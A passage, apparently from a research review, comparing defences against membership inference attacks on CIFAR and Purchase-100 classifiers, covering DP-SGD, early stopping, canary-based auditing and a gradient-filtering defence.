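This casts doubt on *Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference* (2021), which found that on CIFAR-100, stopping training early was at least as good as any amount of DP-SGD noise, and that DP-SGD worked best without noise. The paper measured the attacker's average error, which doesn't show how exposed outliers are. The two studies agree that a real privacy guarantee lowers accuracy, since even the noisiest setting in the 2021 tests had an ε of about 7,000, too high to provide one.

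Canaries may be more extreme than anything in the real data. However, CIFAR-10 does contain mislabelled and ambiguous pictures, and the most exposed picture in Aerni and colleagues' tests was a real one. Purchase-100 probably has few wrong labels, so a customer with unusual purchases may be less exposed than a mislabelled CIFAR-10 picture. None of these studies repeated the comparison of defences on Purchase-100.

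A later paper, *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, follows the same protocol, with 500 canaries and 64 models, for undefended training, RelaxLoss and DP-SGD. For DP-SGD it also estimates ε from the attack's success, because TPR alone does not show how close an attack comes to DP-SGD's privacy guarantee.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tests a defence that drops the records with the largest gradients during training. With 500 canaries and 64 shadow models, a label-only attack of the kind that broke HAMP had a TPR of 0.95% at an FPR of 0.1%. The filter removes the canaries before the network can memorise them, which leaves little for any attack to detect. The paper also describes how to design a canary that the filter misses, and testing the defence against such canaries is the right next step. The effect on accuracy depends on which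 records the filter removes. Dropping mislabelled records does no harm, but rare, correctly labelled customers also have large gradients, and a classifier that never trains on them will probably be less accurate for them.
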